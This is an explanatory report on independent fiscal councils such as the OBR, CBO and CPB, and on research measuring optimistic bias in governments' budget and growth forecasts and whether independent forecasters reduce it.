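# Independent forecasting institutions as a remedy for optimistic official forecasts

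## What is a fiscal council, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A fiscal council, also called an independent fiscal institution, is a publicly funded, non-partisan body that forecasts or checks a country's public finances independently of ministers. The best known are the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in the United States, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in the United Kingdom, and the CPB Netherlands Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis, which is the oldest. Staff numbers range from three to more than 200, according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) catalogue *Fiscal Council Dataset* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025). Some councils are offices of a parliament, some belong to a national audit office, and others stand alone. Most have no direct say over taxes or spending.

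The usual argument for a fiscal council is that a minister who controls the budget forecast has a reason to make it optimistic. Whether a similar body could forecast the capabilities and risks of artificial intelligence (AI) depends first on how well fiscal councils work for budgets.

### What a budget forecast is for

A government sets its budget before it knows how much money it will have. Tax revenue depends on next year's wages, profits and purchases, and some spending, such as unemployment benefit, also depends on the economy. Somebody therefore has to forecast the economy first, then estimate revenue, spending and the gap between them. The official forecast is the one the government uses to set its budget, whoever produces it.

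The outturn is the actual figure, as statisticians later measure it, and the forecast error is the forecast minus the outturn. If a government forecasts growth of 3% and the outturn is 2%, the error is +1 percentage point. The budget balance is negative when there is a deficit. If the forecast balance is −2.9% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the economy produces in a year) and the outturn is −3.3%, the error is +0.4 percentage points. For both growth and the budget balance, a positive error means the forecast was too optimistic.

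Bias is the average forecast error over many forecasts. Accuracy is how small the errors are, whatever their direction. Economists usually measure it by the mean absolute error, which is the average of the errors after dropping their plus and minus signs. Suppose one forecaster makes errors of +2 and −2. The errors cancel, so the bias is zero, but the mean absolute error is 2. A second forecaster makes errors of +1 and +1, so the bias and the mean absolute error are both 1, and this forecaster is more accurate despite being biased.

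Changing the forecaster can remove bias without improving accuracy, and can even make accuracy worse. An unforeseen recession will throw off an unbiased forecast as much as a biased one. Detecting bias also takes a long record, since two optimistic errors in a row may be bad luck.

### How optimism satisfies a fiscal rule

Bias matters most where a government has bound itself by a fiscal rule, a standing numerical limit on its deficit, debt or spending. *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that 122 economies had at least one such rule by the end of 2024. These rules exist because a government in office gains politically from taxing less or spending more than it should, and leaves its successors to pay. *The OBR* (Curtice, Smith and Stone, 2026), a submission to Parliament from the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, points out that the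 rules tend to apply to future years. Whether a government is judged to meet them therefore depends on a forecast.

Suppose, ignoring inflation, that an economy has a GDP of 1,000 this year. Revenue is 40% of GDP, the government plans to spend 442 next year, and its rule limits the deficit to 3% of GDP.

| | Growth forecast of 3% | Growth forecast of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| GDP next year | 1,030 | 1,020 |
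| Revenue | 412 | 408 |
| Planned spending | 442 | 442 |
| Deficit | 30 | 34 |
| Deficit as a share of GDP | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Largest deficit the rule allows | 30.9 | 30.6 |
| Headroom | 0.9 | −3.4 |

Headroom is the margin by which a forecast shows the government meeting its rule. Both columns assume the same tax rates and spending plans but different growth forecasts. The budget meets the rule if the growth forecast is above about 2.8%. With a forecast of 2%, the finance minister has to find 3.4 in spending cuts or extra taxes before presenting the budget, and each of these will meet opposition. If the minister uses 3% and growth turns out to be 2%, the deficit will break the limit, but by then the year will be over and the money spent.

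The ministry can get the same result with an optimistic policy costing, the estimate of what a measure will change compared with not taking it. If the ministry keeps its growth forecast at an honest 2% but adds a new tax that it expects to raise 4, the forecast deficit falls to 30 and the budget passes. If the tax raises only 1, the deficit is 33, or 3.2% of GDP.

In the United Kingdom, a government can pass or fail its fiscal test years before anyone knows the actual budget balance, because the test relies almost entirely on forecasts. The Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026), a report by the members of Parliament who oversee the finance ministry, sets out the present rule. It requires the current budget, which leaves out investment, to be in surplus in 2029–30. The target year will later become the third year of each new forecast.

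Robert Chote, who chaired the OBR for its first ten years, says fiscal councils exist to counter two failings: governments borrow more on average than they should, and they spend the proceeds of temporary booms. In *Has the OBR experiment been worthwhile?*, Chote (2024) writes that they do the second "either cynically or because they fool themselves" about how much the economy has improved. An outside forecaster would help in either case, but it would make much difference only if official forecasts lean towards optimism in practice, as many do.

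### Three ways to bring in an independent body

What a fiscal council should do depends on the problem it is meant to solve. *From fiscal watchdogs to fiscal advocates* (Casey, 2024) quotes the economists Lars Calmfors and Simon Wren-Lewis making this point in 2011. If the main problem is that governments' projections are too optimistic, the council could take over the forecast. If people do not grasp what today's deficits will cost later, long-run calculations might do more good. Countries have settled on three broad arrangements.

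In Britain the council, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), produces the official forecast. A committee of three runs it, and it publishes five-year forecasts of the economy and the public finances twice a year. It also scrutinises the government's policy costings and judges whether the government is on course to meet its fiscal rules. The government still sets those rules, as well as taxes and spending. Under its stated-policy assumption, the OBR must take announced policy as given, however unlikely that policy is to last, and may not examine alternatives. Alonso and colleagues class the British system as "comply or explain", under which the government must use the independent forecast or say publicly why it does not.

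The Dutch government delegates only part of its forecasting to CPB, as Laura van Geest, a former head of CPB, explained in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Ministers have to use CPB's figures for growth, unemployment and interest rates, but make their own budget forecast from them. CPB also publishes a budget forecast, which usually differs only slightly from theirs. A third body, the Council of State, assesses whether the rules have been followed. If the spending ceiling is 200 and the plans come to 202, CPB reports the two numbers and the Council of State judges whether the excess is acceptable. Van Geest thought this made her job easier than that of her British counterparts, because the OBR "owns" the figure that leaves a minister short of money and so gets the blame.

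The CBO instead publishes a forecast that rivals the White House's. It works for both the majority and the minority in Congress, while the President has the Office of Management and Budget, which produces its own economic forecast. Douglas Elmendorf, who directed the CBO from 2009 to 2015, told the same Treasury Committee hearing that neither forecast is, in a sense, the official one. The White House's is official in the narrower sense that it underlies the President's budget proposal. The CBO projects ten years ahead, assuming that current law generally stays in place, and estimates the cost of bills before Congress, which must consider those estimates. This work requires a large staff, which Elmendorf put at more than five times the size of the OBR's.

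In the most common arrangement in the European Union (EU), the finance ministry produces the forecast and the council assesses it. Bulgaria's Fiscal Council, for example, is a five-member committee elected by parliament. Alonso and colleagues note that it has ten days after the ministry publishes its spring and autumn economic forecasts to issue a reasoned opinion, which is not binding. Some councils have a stronger mandate. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's is to "assess and endorse" the government's economic forecasts, according to its Wikipedia entry, so it can withhold its endorsement.

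The minister who would like to assume 3% growth where an impartial forecaster expects 2% faces different limits in different countries. In the UK or the Netherlands, the 3% does not get into the budget unless the council believes it. In the United States, the President can publish it, but the CBO will separately publish its 2%, which opponents can quote. In Bulgaria, the 3% stays in the budget unless the council's criticism embarrasses the ministry into changing it. Protection against bias is strongest in the first arrangement and weakest in the last, but the stronger the protection, the more power elected politicians have to give away.

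### Why countries founded them

The Dutch cabinet founded the first council, CPB, in September 1945 to provide economic knowledge for rebuilding the country after the war, not to correct optimistic forecasts. It put the economist Jan Tinbergen in charge. There was some argument over whether the bureau should recommend policies or only analyse them. According to CPB's own history, the government chose analysis "with conviction", and a 1947 law gave the bureau its legal basis.

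CPB's control over the official forecast came about almost as a by-product. In *The World's Oldest Fiscal Watchdog* (2012), Bos and Teulings, who both worked at CPB, trace it to the 1946 budget. The finance ministry based its estimates of revenue and spending on CPB's economic forecasts, and from then on it had no say over the forecasts of growth, unemployment, inflation and wages. This limited the room for political manipulation. It also suited the ministry, because its figures now carried more weight when it bargained with the spending departments.

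In the United States, the issue was the balance of power between Congress and the President. A 1921 law made the President responsible for proposing an annual budget and gave him a budget bureau. Congress had no comparable source of figures. It relied on the executive branch but was "often suspicious" of what it heard, according to Brookings' *40th anniversary of the Congressional Budget Office*. The conflict peaked under Richard Nixon, who signed spending bills and then refused to spend money on programmes he disliked, a practice known as impoundment. Congress responded in July 1974 with an act that restricted impoundment and created the CBO, which opened the following February.

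Joyce (2024), in *The Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act at 50*, notes that the act set no fiscal rule and no target for the size of the budget. Its purpose was to let Congress challenge the President's priorities with its own numbers. Joyce also thinks the CBO has kept presidents more honest in their proposals, but that was a side effect of helping Congress.

Britain is the clearest case of a council created to counter optimistic forecasts. Before 2010 the Treasury's forecasts were formally those of the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister. Governments had long been uneasy about publishing them. Publication began in 1947, stopped in 1951, and started and stopped again before becoming permanent in 1968. Chote quotes Alec Cairncross, a senior government economist, who explained in 1969 that an official forecast "becomes in the act of publication a plan", which the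 opposition can then attack. Fiscal rules later gave ministers another reason to want optimistic forecasts. Curtice and colleagues recall that, under the early rules, outsiders suspected the Treasury of starting from the result it wanted and adjusting the forecast to produce it.

George Osborne set up the OBR within days of becoming Chancellor in May 2010. In *Speech by the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Rt Hon George Osborne MP*, he said he wanted to remove "the temptation to fiddle the figures". He expected the new office to make life harder for himself and his successors, which he called "the whole point". The OBR got several legal protections, including a veto for Parliament's Treasury Committee over appointments to its leadership.

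Most European councils are younger still. The financial crisis of 2007–09 and the government debt crisis that followed left many countries with large deficits and damaged credit, and the EU responded in part by requiring independent oversight of national budgets. An expert from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly rich countries, told the Portuguese outlet ECO News that councils multiplied around 2012 to 2014. Austria's dates from 2013 and Bulgaria's from 2015. Even the Netherlands, which already had CPB, passed a law in 2013 that assigned the Council of State to monitor EU fiscal rules. In these countries, the demand came partly from outside and was for oversight, which a council can provide without making the official forecast.

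### How many there are

The IMF counted 54 fiscal councils at the end of 2024, more than double the number in 2010. It counts any permanent agency with a mandate to assess fiscal policy publicly and free of partisan influence, if the agency is active and visible, for instance by keeping its website up to date. The recent growth has come from emerging economies, where the number of councils rose from 12 in 2014 to 21 in 2024. Alonso and colleagues find that 81% of councils assess forecasts and 31% prepare them. Only a handful of governments must use their council's forecast in the budget.

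The OECD's *Independent fiscal institutions* counts fewer councils because it covers only national bodies in OECD member countries. It lists 35 councils, and 29 of the 38 members have at least one. Fifteen of the councils forecast the economy, the public finances or both, but most of these forecasts are alternatives to the government's own. In the OECD's database for 2021, Curtice and colleagues found only three councils responsible for an official forecast: the OBR, CPB and Belgium's Federal Planning Bureau. They add that, in the IMF's data, four countries use a council's forecast in their budgets.

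The count of three may be too high. The database puts forecasts of the economy and of the public finances into one category, but by van Geest's account CPB belongs there only for its economic forecasts, because Dutch ministers make their own budget forecast. The Scottish Fiscal Commission produces official forecasts for the Scottish Government, but the OECD's count of national bodies excludes it.

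## How optimistic are governments' own forecasts, and why?

On average, governments forecast more growth and smaller deficits than they get, and the bias increases the further ahead they forecast. The widest comparison of official forecasts with outcomes is Jeffrey Frankel's *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011), which covers 33 countries. Twenty-six are European, and the others are the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Chile, Mexico and South Africa. Europe dominates because the EU requires its members to report their forecasts. Few developing countries publish theirs, so the results may not hold for poorer countries.

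*Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone* (Frankel and Schreger, 2013) uses an expanded version of the same data, limited to the 24 countries with at least ten years of budget forecasts, 17 of them European. Because the data overlap, this study refines the first one and does not independently confirm it.

| Average forecast error | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
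|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 33 countries (percentage points) | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Budget balance, 33 countries (% of GDP) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Budget balance, 24 countries (% of GDP) | 0.28 | 0.93 | 1.90 |
| Budget balance, 17 European countries (% of GDP) | 0.52 | 1.29 | 2.4 |

One-year forecast errors are small, but three-year errors are large enough to change what a government would decide. A European government that forecast a balanced budget three years ahead would, on average, have ended up with a deficit of 2.4% of GDP. In the United States and the United Kingdom, the three-year bias was around 3% of GDP. This was about as large as their average deficit, which means their governments were, on average, forecasting that the deficit would disappear within three years.

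Optimism about growth explains much of the optimism about budgets. Frankel estimates that when growth falls one percentage point short of the forecast, the budget balance is worse by about half a percent of GDP. At that rate, the 1.8-point bias in three-year growth forecasts would account for about 0.9 points of the 1.5-point bias in budget forecasts.

### Growth forecasts in four EU countries

*Improving fiscal policy in the EU*, the working-paper version of a study by Jonung and Larch (2004), found the same bias in growth forecasts before the financial crisis. It measured the errors in the one-year-ahead growth forecasts behind the budgets of the four largest EU economies from 1987 to 2004. The average error was 0.76 percentage points in Italy, 0.61 in Germany and 0.42 in France. In the United Kingdom it was practically zero, at −0.04, even though the Treasury had less information because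 it published its forecast in March, months before the other three.

Jonung and Larch (2006) suggest in the published version, *Improving fiscal policy in the EU*, that the bias "may be politically motivated". A government that forecasts strong growth looks successful, can put off tax rises and spending cuts, and can appear to keep its election promises. If growth then disappoints, it can blame bad luck. In the working paper, they called this a "working hypothesis". They inferred the motive from who benefited and did not observe it directly.

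One way to test the idea is to compare governments with a forecaster that does not have to win national elections. A discussant of the article, in Economic Policy's *Improving fiscal policy in the EU* (2013), compared the governments' errors with those of the European Commission, the EU's executive, for the same countries. The German and Italian biases are higher in these figures than in the working paper.

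| Average error in growth forecasts (percentage points) | Government | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| France | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Italy | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| United Kingdom | −0.02 | −0.16 |

In Germany, the Commission's average error was only a quarter of the government's, so political motives could explain much of the government's optimism. In Italy, the Commission's average error was more than half the government's, so much of the bias there may have been an honest mistake. However, the Commission gets some of its information from governments and may have picked up some of their optimism.

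### Booms and long horizons

Forecasts are most optimistic when the economy is doing well. Frankel and Schreger find that, when a European country's output was 1% above its long-run trend, its budget forecast was too optimistic by an extra 0.6% of GDP for the next year, 1.4% for two years ahead and 1.9% for three. They interpret this as wishful thinking. A boom brings in revenue that ministers would like to believe is permanent, and a forecast for three years ahead is harder to contradict than one for next year.

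Both patterns could also arise without any political motive. Economists can reliably identify a boom only after growth has slowed and the trend is clear. Forecasters who failed to foresee the slowdown will then look over-optimistic. Frankel and Schreger acknowledge that their estimate of the trend uses later data, but say the result generally holds if they use recent growth instead.

Honest mistakes could also explain why forecasts are more optimistic at longer horizons, because errors about trend growth add up. If a ministry overestimates growth by half a percentage point a year, GDP will be about 1.5% below the forecast after three years, and tax revenue will be lower too.

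Governments also forecast deficits and surpluses differently, which is a stronger sign of motive. For each extra 1% of GDP of deficit, European governments forecast an improvement of about 0.47% of GDP over the following year, but the actual improvement was about 0.17%. They did not forecast that surpluses would shrink in the same way. The pattern is less clear at longer horizons. Two years ahead, governments expected surpluses to shrink about as fast as deficits, but three years ahead they again expected deficits to shrink faster.

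### The 3% limit

The Stability and Growth Pact, the EU's main set of fiscal rules, limits every member country's deficit to 3% of GDP, but only countries that use the euro can be fined for breaking the pact.

Frankel and Schreger found only one case before the 2008 crisis of a euro-area government forecasting a deficit above 3% of GDP two years ahead, although actual deficits often exceeded that level. Euro members were more likely than European countries outside the euro to run deficits above 3%, even though they were less likely to forecast them.

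The bias was largest in countries that were already over the 3% deficit limit. Among governments with deficits above 3% when they made their forecasts, those in the euro area were more optimistic than those outside it by about 1.7% of GDP at one year and about 2% at two years. Honest misjudgement of growth does not easily explain this gap, since exceeding a legal limit gives forecasters no reason to predict growth less accurately.

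The 3% deficit limit seems to have affected even the Commission's forecasts. Gilbert and de Jong, two economists at the Dutch central bank, examined its spring forecasts for the current year in 27 countries in *Does the Stability and Growth Pact induce a bias in the EC's fiscal forecasts?* (2014). They used information from before each forecast to estimate which governments expected a deficit above 3%. For euro members in that position, the Commission's forecasts were too optimistic by about 1.3% of GDP. They could not establish such an effect for countries outside the euro. They attribute the bias to the Commission's dependence on national officials for information, because officials whose country is about to break the rule have a reason to supply a favourable picture.

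### How a rule can make forecasts worse

Under the Pact, a forecast deficit above 3% can start a formal procedure against a government. This gives the government a reason to raise its growth forecast so that its forecast deficit stays within the limit, as in the earlier budget example. Frankel borrows the phrase "planning to cheat" to describe this behaviour.

Frankel's first study found that countries under the EU's Stability and Growth Pact made more optimistic budget forecasts than others, especially in booms. His later study with Schreger allowed for the size of the deficit and the state of the economy, and found no significant extra bias from euro membership alone. Euro members' errors were similar to other countries' much of the time, but became much larger when the deficit was above 3% of GDP.

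Some rules limit the structural deficit, which is the deficit after removing the temporary effects of a boom or recession. Such rules let a government borrow more in bad times, but they also let it use optimism about trend output to excuse a larger deficit than planned. The government can say that the economy is temporarily below its trend and that the structural deficit is on target. Trend output is hard to estimate even years later, so this claim is hard to disprove.

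A rule is less likely to have this effect if it applies to actual results rather than forecasts. Frankel studied countries in the five years before they joined the euro, when admission depended on their actual deficits. Their growth forecasts were too optimistic, but he found no such bias in their budget forecasts.

Evidence from Italian towns also suggests that rules can improve forecasts. In 2001 Italy lifted its budget restrictions for municipalities with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants, and in 2002 it introduced severe penalties for breaking the restrictions that remained. Picchio and Santolini's *Fiscal rules and budget forecast errors of Italian municipalities* found that revenue forecast errors in the exempted towns grew by 26%. This measures the size of the errors, so it is evidence about accuracy more than bias. SIEP's *Fiscal rules and the reliability of public investment plans* summarises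 another study, covering about 8,000 municipalities, which supports the idea that limits on actual spending make spending plans more realistic.

### The 2008 crisis

The financial crisis, which almost nobody foresaw, makes the average bias look larger than it would in normal times. Most of Frankel and Schreger's European data run from 1999 to 2011. The three-year-ahead forecasts made from 2005 to 2008 were all for years of crisis or its aftermath, and they make up a large part of the sample.

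Between 1994 and 2006, the current-year budget forecasts that Ireland sent to the European Commission were too pessimistic by an average of 1.2% of GDP, according to *The political economy of EDP fiscal forecasts* (Pina and Venes, 2007), which covers 15 EU governments. In Frankel and Schreger's data, which include the crisis, Ireland is one of the three most optimistic countries, with Greece and Portugal. The two studies look at different forecast horizons, but the collapse of the Irish banks is probably the main reason for the difference.

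The crisis cannot explain the errors that Jonung and Larch found, because their data end in 2004. It also cannot explain why euro members avoided forecasting deficits above 3% before 2008. When Frankel and Schreger repeated part of their analysis for 1999 to 2007, they again found that euro members with larger deficits made more optimistic forecasts. In their comparison of countries above the limit, they removed each year's average error, which takes out the effect the crisis had on all countries. But they acknowledge that the crisis hit these euro members particularly hard, so 1.7% probably overstates the effect of the rule.

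Gilbert and de Jong's results are similar. The Commission's average error was close to zero from 2001 to 2007 and about 0.5% of GDP from 2008 to 2012, but the bias for euro members expecting deficits above 3% of GDP appears in both periods. Before the crisis, however, the estimated bias for countries outside the euro was about as large, though not statistically significant. The threat of fines may therefore matter less than the full sample suggests.

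### Honest misjudgement of growth

Cronin and McQuinn (2020), in *Are official forecasts of output growth in the EU still biased?*, found that governments in 23 EU countries underestimated growth from 2013 to 2018, after the crisis. The governments forecast average growth of 2.12% for the current year, and actual growth was 2.38%. For the following year, they forecast 2.36%, and growth was 2.69%. The Commission, which had no reason to mislead anyone, was slightly more pessimistic than the governments. These results are evidence against the idea that governments are always optimistic for political reasons.

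The likely cause is that forecasters expect the recent past to continue. For each extra percentage point of growth in the previous year, both governments and the Commission raised their forecasts for the current year by about half a point. Europe was recovering from a recession, so forecasters who relied on recent growth expected too little growth. In a long boom, the same habit would make them expect too much. This kind of error would remain if an independent body took over the forecast.

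Cronin and McQuinn mention another possibility, that the closer supervision introduced after the crisis made governments overcautious. In his earlier and wider sample, Frankel found that governments were too optimistic in slumps as well as booms, expecting booms to last and recessions to end quickly. This suggests that forecasters do not always project the recent past, since honest extrapolation would have made them too gloomy in a recession. Their optimism in recessions is consistent with both an honest but mistaken belief that economies recover quickly and a wish for good news.

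### Ministries that lean cautious

Many governments' forecasts are too pessimistic. In Pina and Venes's data, ten of the 15 governments were too pessimistic about the current year's budget on average, and only Greece, France, Italy, Portugal and the United Kingdom were too optimistic. Sweden and Luxembourg were too pessimistic by more than 1% of GDP. Frankel's sample also includes cautious forecasters, among them Canada, New Zealand, South Africa and Chile.

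As these countries show, not every finance ministry exaggerates, but caution can have a political motive too. A minister who expects to be blamed for missing a target has a reason to forecast cautiously. Canada underestimated its deficits in the late 1980s and early 1990s. After strengthening its budget rules, it overestimated them from 1994 to 2004, perhaps to reduce the risk of missing its balanced-budget target.

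Frankel raises another innocent explanation for optimistic budgets. A ministry may know that spending tends to overrun and still publish an ambitious target because it hopes to keep other departments' spending closer to it. This could explain biased budget forecasts, but not why the same governments overestimate growth, because no department can be told to deliver growth.

Optimism before elections is harder to explain as honest error. The governments Pina and Venes studied were mostly cautious, but their budget forecasts became more optimistic when an election was coming, and the effect was stronger after the Pact came into force. Gilbert and de Jong found that a planned election added about 0.8% of GDP to the excess optimism in the Commission's budget forecasts.

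## Are forecasts less biased in countries with independent forecasters?

Forecasts are probably less biased in countries with independent forecasters, but the difference is modest. Private forecasters are less optimistic than finance ministries on average, and the few countries that leave the growth forecast to an independent body have had little bias at short horizons. Where the ministry still makes the forecast and a fiscal council only checks it, the evidence that errors are smaller is stronger than the evidence that forecasts are less optimistic. Nobody has firmly established that the councils caused either difference.

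### Chile's expert panels

Chile took the estimates most open to wishful thinking away from ministers without creating a forecasting office. Since 2000 its governments have set spending by a target for the structural balance, which leaves room for optimism about trend output. Chile also depends on copper, so its ministry could be just as optimistic about the long-run copper price. Two panels of outside experts therefore supply these estimates:

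1. Each member of the first panel tells the ministry how fast investment, the labour force and productivity are likely to grow over the next few years.
2. The ministry drops the highest and lowest answers, averages the rest and uses a standard formula to turn them into an estimate of trend GDP.
3. Each member of the second panel estimates the average copper price over the next ten years, and the ministry again drops the extremes and averages the rest.
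4. The ministry works out how much revenue it would collect if GDP were on trend and copper sold at the panel's price.
5. That revenue and the target for the structural balance together determine how much the government may spend.

If copper sells for $4 a pound and the panel's long-run price estimate is $3, the government has to treat the revenue from the extra dollar as temporary and save it. Because the ministry drops the extreme answers, one panel member with a political motive cannot move the average far.

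Frankel's 2011 study presented Chile as a model because its official forecasts were not too optimistic on average. Frankel and Schreger (2016), in *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, write that the panels "presumably" explain why this was true of its budget forecasts even in booms. Their own figures leave room for doubt, because over 15 years Chile's one-year-ahead budget forecasts were too pessimistic by an average of 0.86% of GDP, compared with 0.94% for private forecasters, who were under no such rule. Copper prices rose much further in the 2000s than most people expected, which would have made almost any forecast of Chile's budget look cautious.

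Chile's panels also do not forecast next year's growth; the ministry does. Its growth forecasts were too optimistic by 0.35 percentage points on average, compared with 0.09 for private forecasters. Chile's experience is therefore better evidence that outsiders can set the assumptions behind a fiscal rule than that they can remove bias from the whole forecast.

### Private forecasts as a benchmark

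Frankel and Schreger mainly asked whether private forecasters share governments' optimism. They matched the average forecast from Consensus Economics, which surveys private forecasters every month, with official forecasts published within two months of it. Their data usually run to 2013 and cover up to 26 countries for growth, but only 12 for the budget balance.

| Average forecast error | Official | Private | Difference | Standard error of difference |
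|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget balance, one year ahead (% of GDP) | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Budget balance, two years ahead (% of GDP) | 1.06 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Growth, one year ahead (percentage points) | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Growth, two years ahead (percentage points) | 1.24 | 1.11 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The standard error measures how far chance could have moved an estimate. Economists usually take an effect seriously when it is at least twice its standard error. All four differences are at least that large, so chance is unlikely to explain why governments were more optimistic than private forecasters.

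Adopting private forecasts would have removed about three quarters of the bias in governments' one-year budget forecasts, but only about a tenth of the bias in their two-year growth forecasts, because private forecasters were almost as wrong about growth two years ahead. They did not foresee the 2008 crisis either. Frankel and Schreger acknowledge that private forecasts help much less when everybody is mistaken than when a government is being optimistic on purpose.

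A gap between the official and private forecasts is also a useful sign that the official one is too optimistic. For each percentage point by which a government's forecast of next year's growth exceeded the private one, its forecast error was about 0.7 points larger, after allowing for shocks that hit all countries in the same year. For budget forecasts, the relationship was clear only two years ahead. The gap was better for identifying habitually optimistic governments than for identifying the years in which a government was more optimistic than usual. In 11 of 12 years, for example, Greece's government predicted more growth than private forecasters did.

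Comparing official and private forecasts also helps to show governments' motives. Euro-area governments avoided forecasting deficits above the EU's limit of 3% of GDP, but private forecasters predicted such deficits freely and were usually right. If honest uncertainty had kept official forecasts below 3%, private forecasts should have shown the same pattern.

None of this tests the effect of a fiscal council. Private forecasters have no official role, and if a government had to use their average forecast, it would have a reason to influence them. Canada bases its budgets on private forecasts, and its official budget forecasts have been too pessimistic. Frankel and Schreger suggest that the use of private forecasts explains this pessimism, but private forecasters were about as pessimistic about Canada's budget as its government was.

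### Outsiders who rely on the ministry for information

Merola and Pérez (2012), in *Fiscal forecast errors*, compared the deficit forecasts of 15 EU governments from 1999 to 2007 with those of "independent agencies", by which they mean the European Commission and the OECD, not fiscal councils. They used forecasts made in spring and autumn for the current year and the next.

Across all the forecasts, the governments' errors did not differ detectably from those of the Commission and the OECD. All three forecasters were slightly too pessimistic on average. In election years, however, their forecasts became more optimistic by an average of 0.44% of GDP. The effect was strongest for governments, but it also appeared in the Commission's and the OECD's forecasts.

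Merola and Pérez attribute this to finance ministries having information that outsiders lack. Suppose public data point to a deficit of 3% of GDP, and the ministry forecasts 2.5%. The ministry may have seen unpublished figures that show tax revenue rising, or it may be trying to make the government look good before an election. Outsiders cannot tell which, so they risk losing real information if they ignore the forecast and copying a political bias if they follow it. In practice, they move partway towards the ministry's figure and adopt part of any bias in it.

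The pattern of accuracy fits this account. The Commission and the OECD were at least as accurate as governments when forecasting the next year's deficit. By the autumn of that year, governments had become more accurate than both, probably because they could see how much their departments were spending.

Governments did show more optimism than the two organisations in good times and in their spring forecasts for the current year, when there is still time to correct the budget. Merola and Pérez (2013) state the main conclusion more mildly in the journal version of *Fiscal forecast errors*, writing that international forecasts suffered "to some extent" from the same problems as official ones.

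The Commission's more recent economic forecasts look better. Axioglou, Ratto and Roman (2025) found its near-term forecasts largely unbiased, and about as accurate on growth as those of other international institutions. Outsiders can forecast growth more easily than the deficit because the ministry holds much less of the information needed to forecast growth. To forecast deficits better than the Commission, a national council therefore needs access to the ministry's data as well as freedom from its control.

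### Fiscal councils in the EU

The IMF's *Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2018) is the most detailed test of fiscal councils themselves. It combines the IMF's list of councils with the forecasts that 27 EU countries have sent to the European Commission under a system that began in 1999. It measures the primary balance, the budget balance before interest payments.

In a simple comparison, forecasts of the primary balance were less optimistic by about 0.7% of GDP where a council existed, and growth forecasts by a little over 0.1 percentage points. Other factors could explain these gaps, since countries with councils may differ in other ways and most councils date from after the financial crisis. Beetsma and colleagues therefore estimated how forecasts changed within each country once it had a council. They allowed for shocks common to all countries in a year, the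 strength of the country's fiscal rules, its public debt and the state of its economy.

| Estimated effect of having a council | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in growth forecasts (percentage points) | −0.34 | 0.29 |
| Bias in primary-balance forecasts (% of GDP) | −0.74 | 0.53 |
| Mean absolute error in growth forecasts (percentage points) | +0.25 | 0.43 |
| Mean absolute error in primary-balance forecasts (% of GDP) | −1.13 | 0.60 |

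Beetsma and colleagues conclude that councils are associated with "more accurate and possibly less optimistic fiscal forecasts". They say "possibly" because both estimates for bias point to less optimism but could easily be the result of chance. For the primary balance, the true effect on bias could plausibly lie anywhere from a reduction of 1.8% of GDP to an increase of 0.3%. When they allowed two years for a council to have an effect, the estimate was −0.64 with a smaller standard error of 0.33, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

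The claim that forecasts are "more accurate" is also cautious. It applies to budget forecasts but not to growth forecasts, for which the estimate points to slightly larger errors but is indistinguishable from zero. The budget result falls just short of the usual standard of evidence, but if it is right, a council would cut the typical error by about two thirds. The published version of *Independent fiscal councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2019) kept the same wording and called the evidence "tentative".

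One plausible reason for councils to matter more for budget forecasts than for growth forecasts is that few outsiders have the data to forecast the budget in detail, so a council may be the ministry's first serious competitor. Banks, research institutes and international organisations all publish growth forecasts, so it is easy to spot a ministry whose growth forecast strays far from theirs.

Beetsma and colleagues are more certain about fiscal rules than about councils. Stronger rules went with more optimistic forecasts of the primary balance, and that estimate was almost three times its standard error. There was also some sign that councils restrained growth forecasts less where rules were strong. Councils may therefore have the least effect where governments are most tempted to be optimistic.

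### The EU's 2013 requirement

In May 2013 the EU required euro area governments to base their budgets and medium-term plans on economic forecasts that an independent body had produced or endorsed. For budget forecasts, governments need only state whether an independent body produced or endorsed them.

Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Slovenia continued to rely on independent forecasters. In most other euro-area countries, the ministry kept producing the forecast and a council began to assess it. Italy's Parliamentary Budget Office first checks the growth forecast that assumes unchanged policy, then the one that includes the government's new measures. It runs its own economic model and compares the results with those of three research institutes. In the early years, the government more than once lowered its forecast after the office objected.

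In 2017, the councils in France, Cyprus, Estonia, Lithuania and Malta compared their ministry's forecast with other forecasters' instead of making their own. Several avoided saying outright whether they endorsed the ministry's forecast. France's council called the growth forecast for 2017 imprudent, but the government left it unchanged.

Cronin and McQuinn found that EU growth forecasts were too pessimistic from 2013 to 2018, and their results don't support the view that independent bodies make forecasts unbiased. The forecasts were also not very informative. When a government's forecast for the following year was one percentage point higher, growth turned out only about 0.3 points higher. Cronin and McQuinn suggest that many councils lacked the legal standing or the staff to do the job properly, and that EU rules still put more weight on a government's plans than on its results.

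The study shows that forecasts can be biased in a system with many councils, but it can't isolate the councils' effect because it doesn't compare countries with and without them, or the years before and after 2013. It also groups countries where an independent body produces the forecasts with countries where a council only assesses them.

### Producing a forecast and assessing one

Commission staff, whose work Cronin and McQuinn summarise, compared growth forecasts for 2000–07 with those for 2014–16, leaving out the crisis. In Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, where an independent body produced the forecast throughout, the average error was almost zero in both periods. In France, Ireland, Italy, Portugal, Spain and Sweden, where councils had begun to assess the ministry's forecast, forecasts went from slightly optimistic to cautious. Accuracy did not improve, but governments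 in the later period had to submit their forecasts several months earlier in the year, when they had less information.

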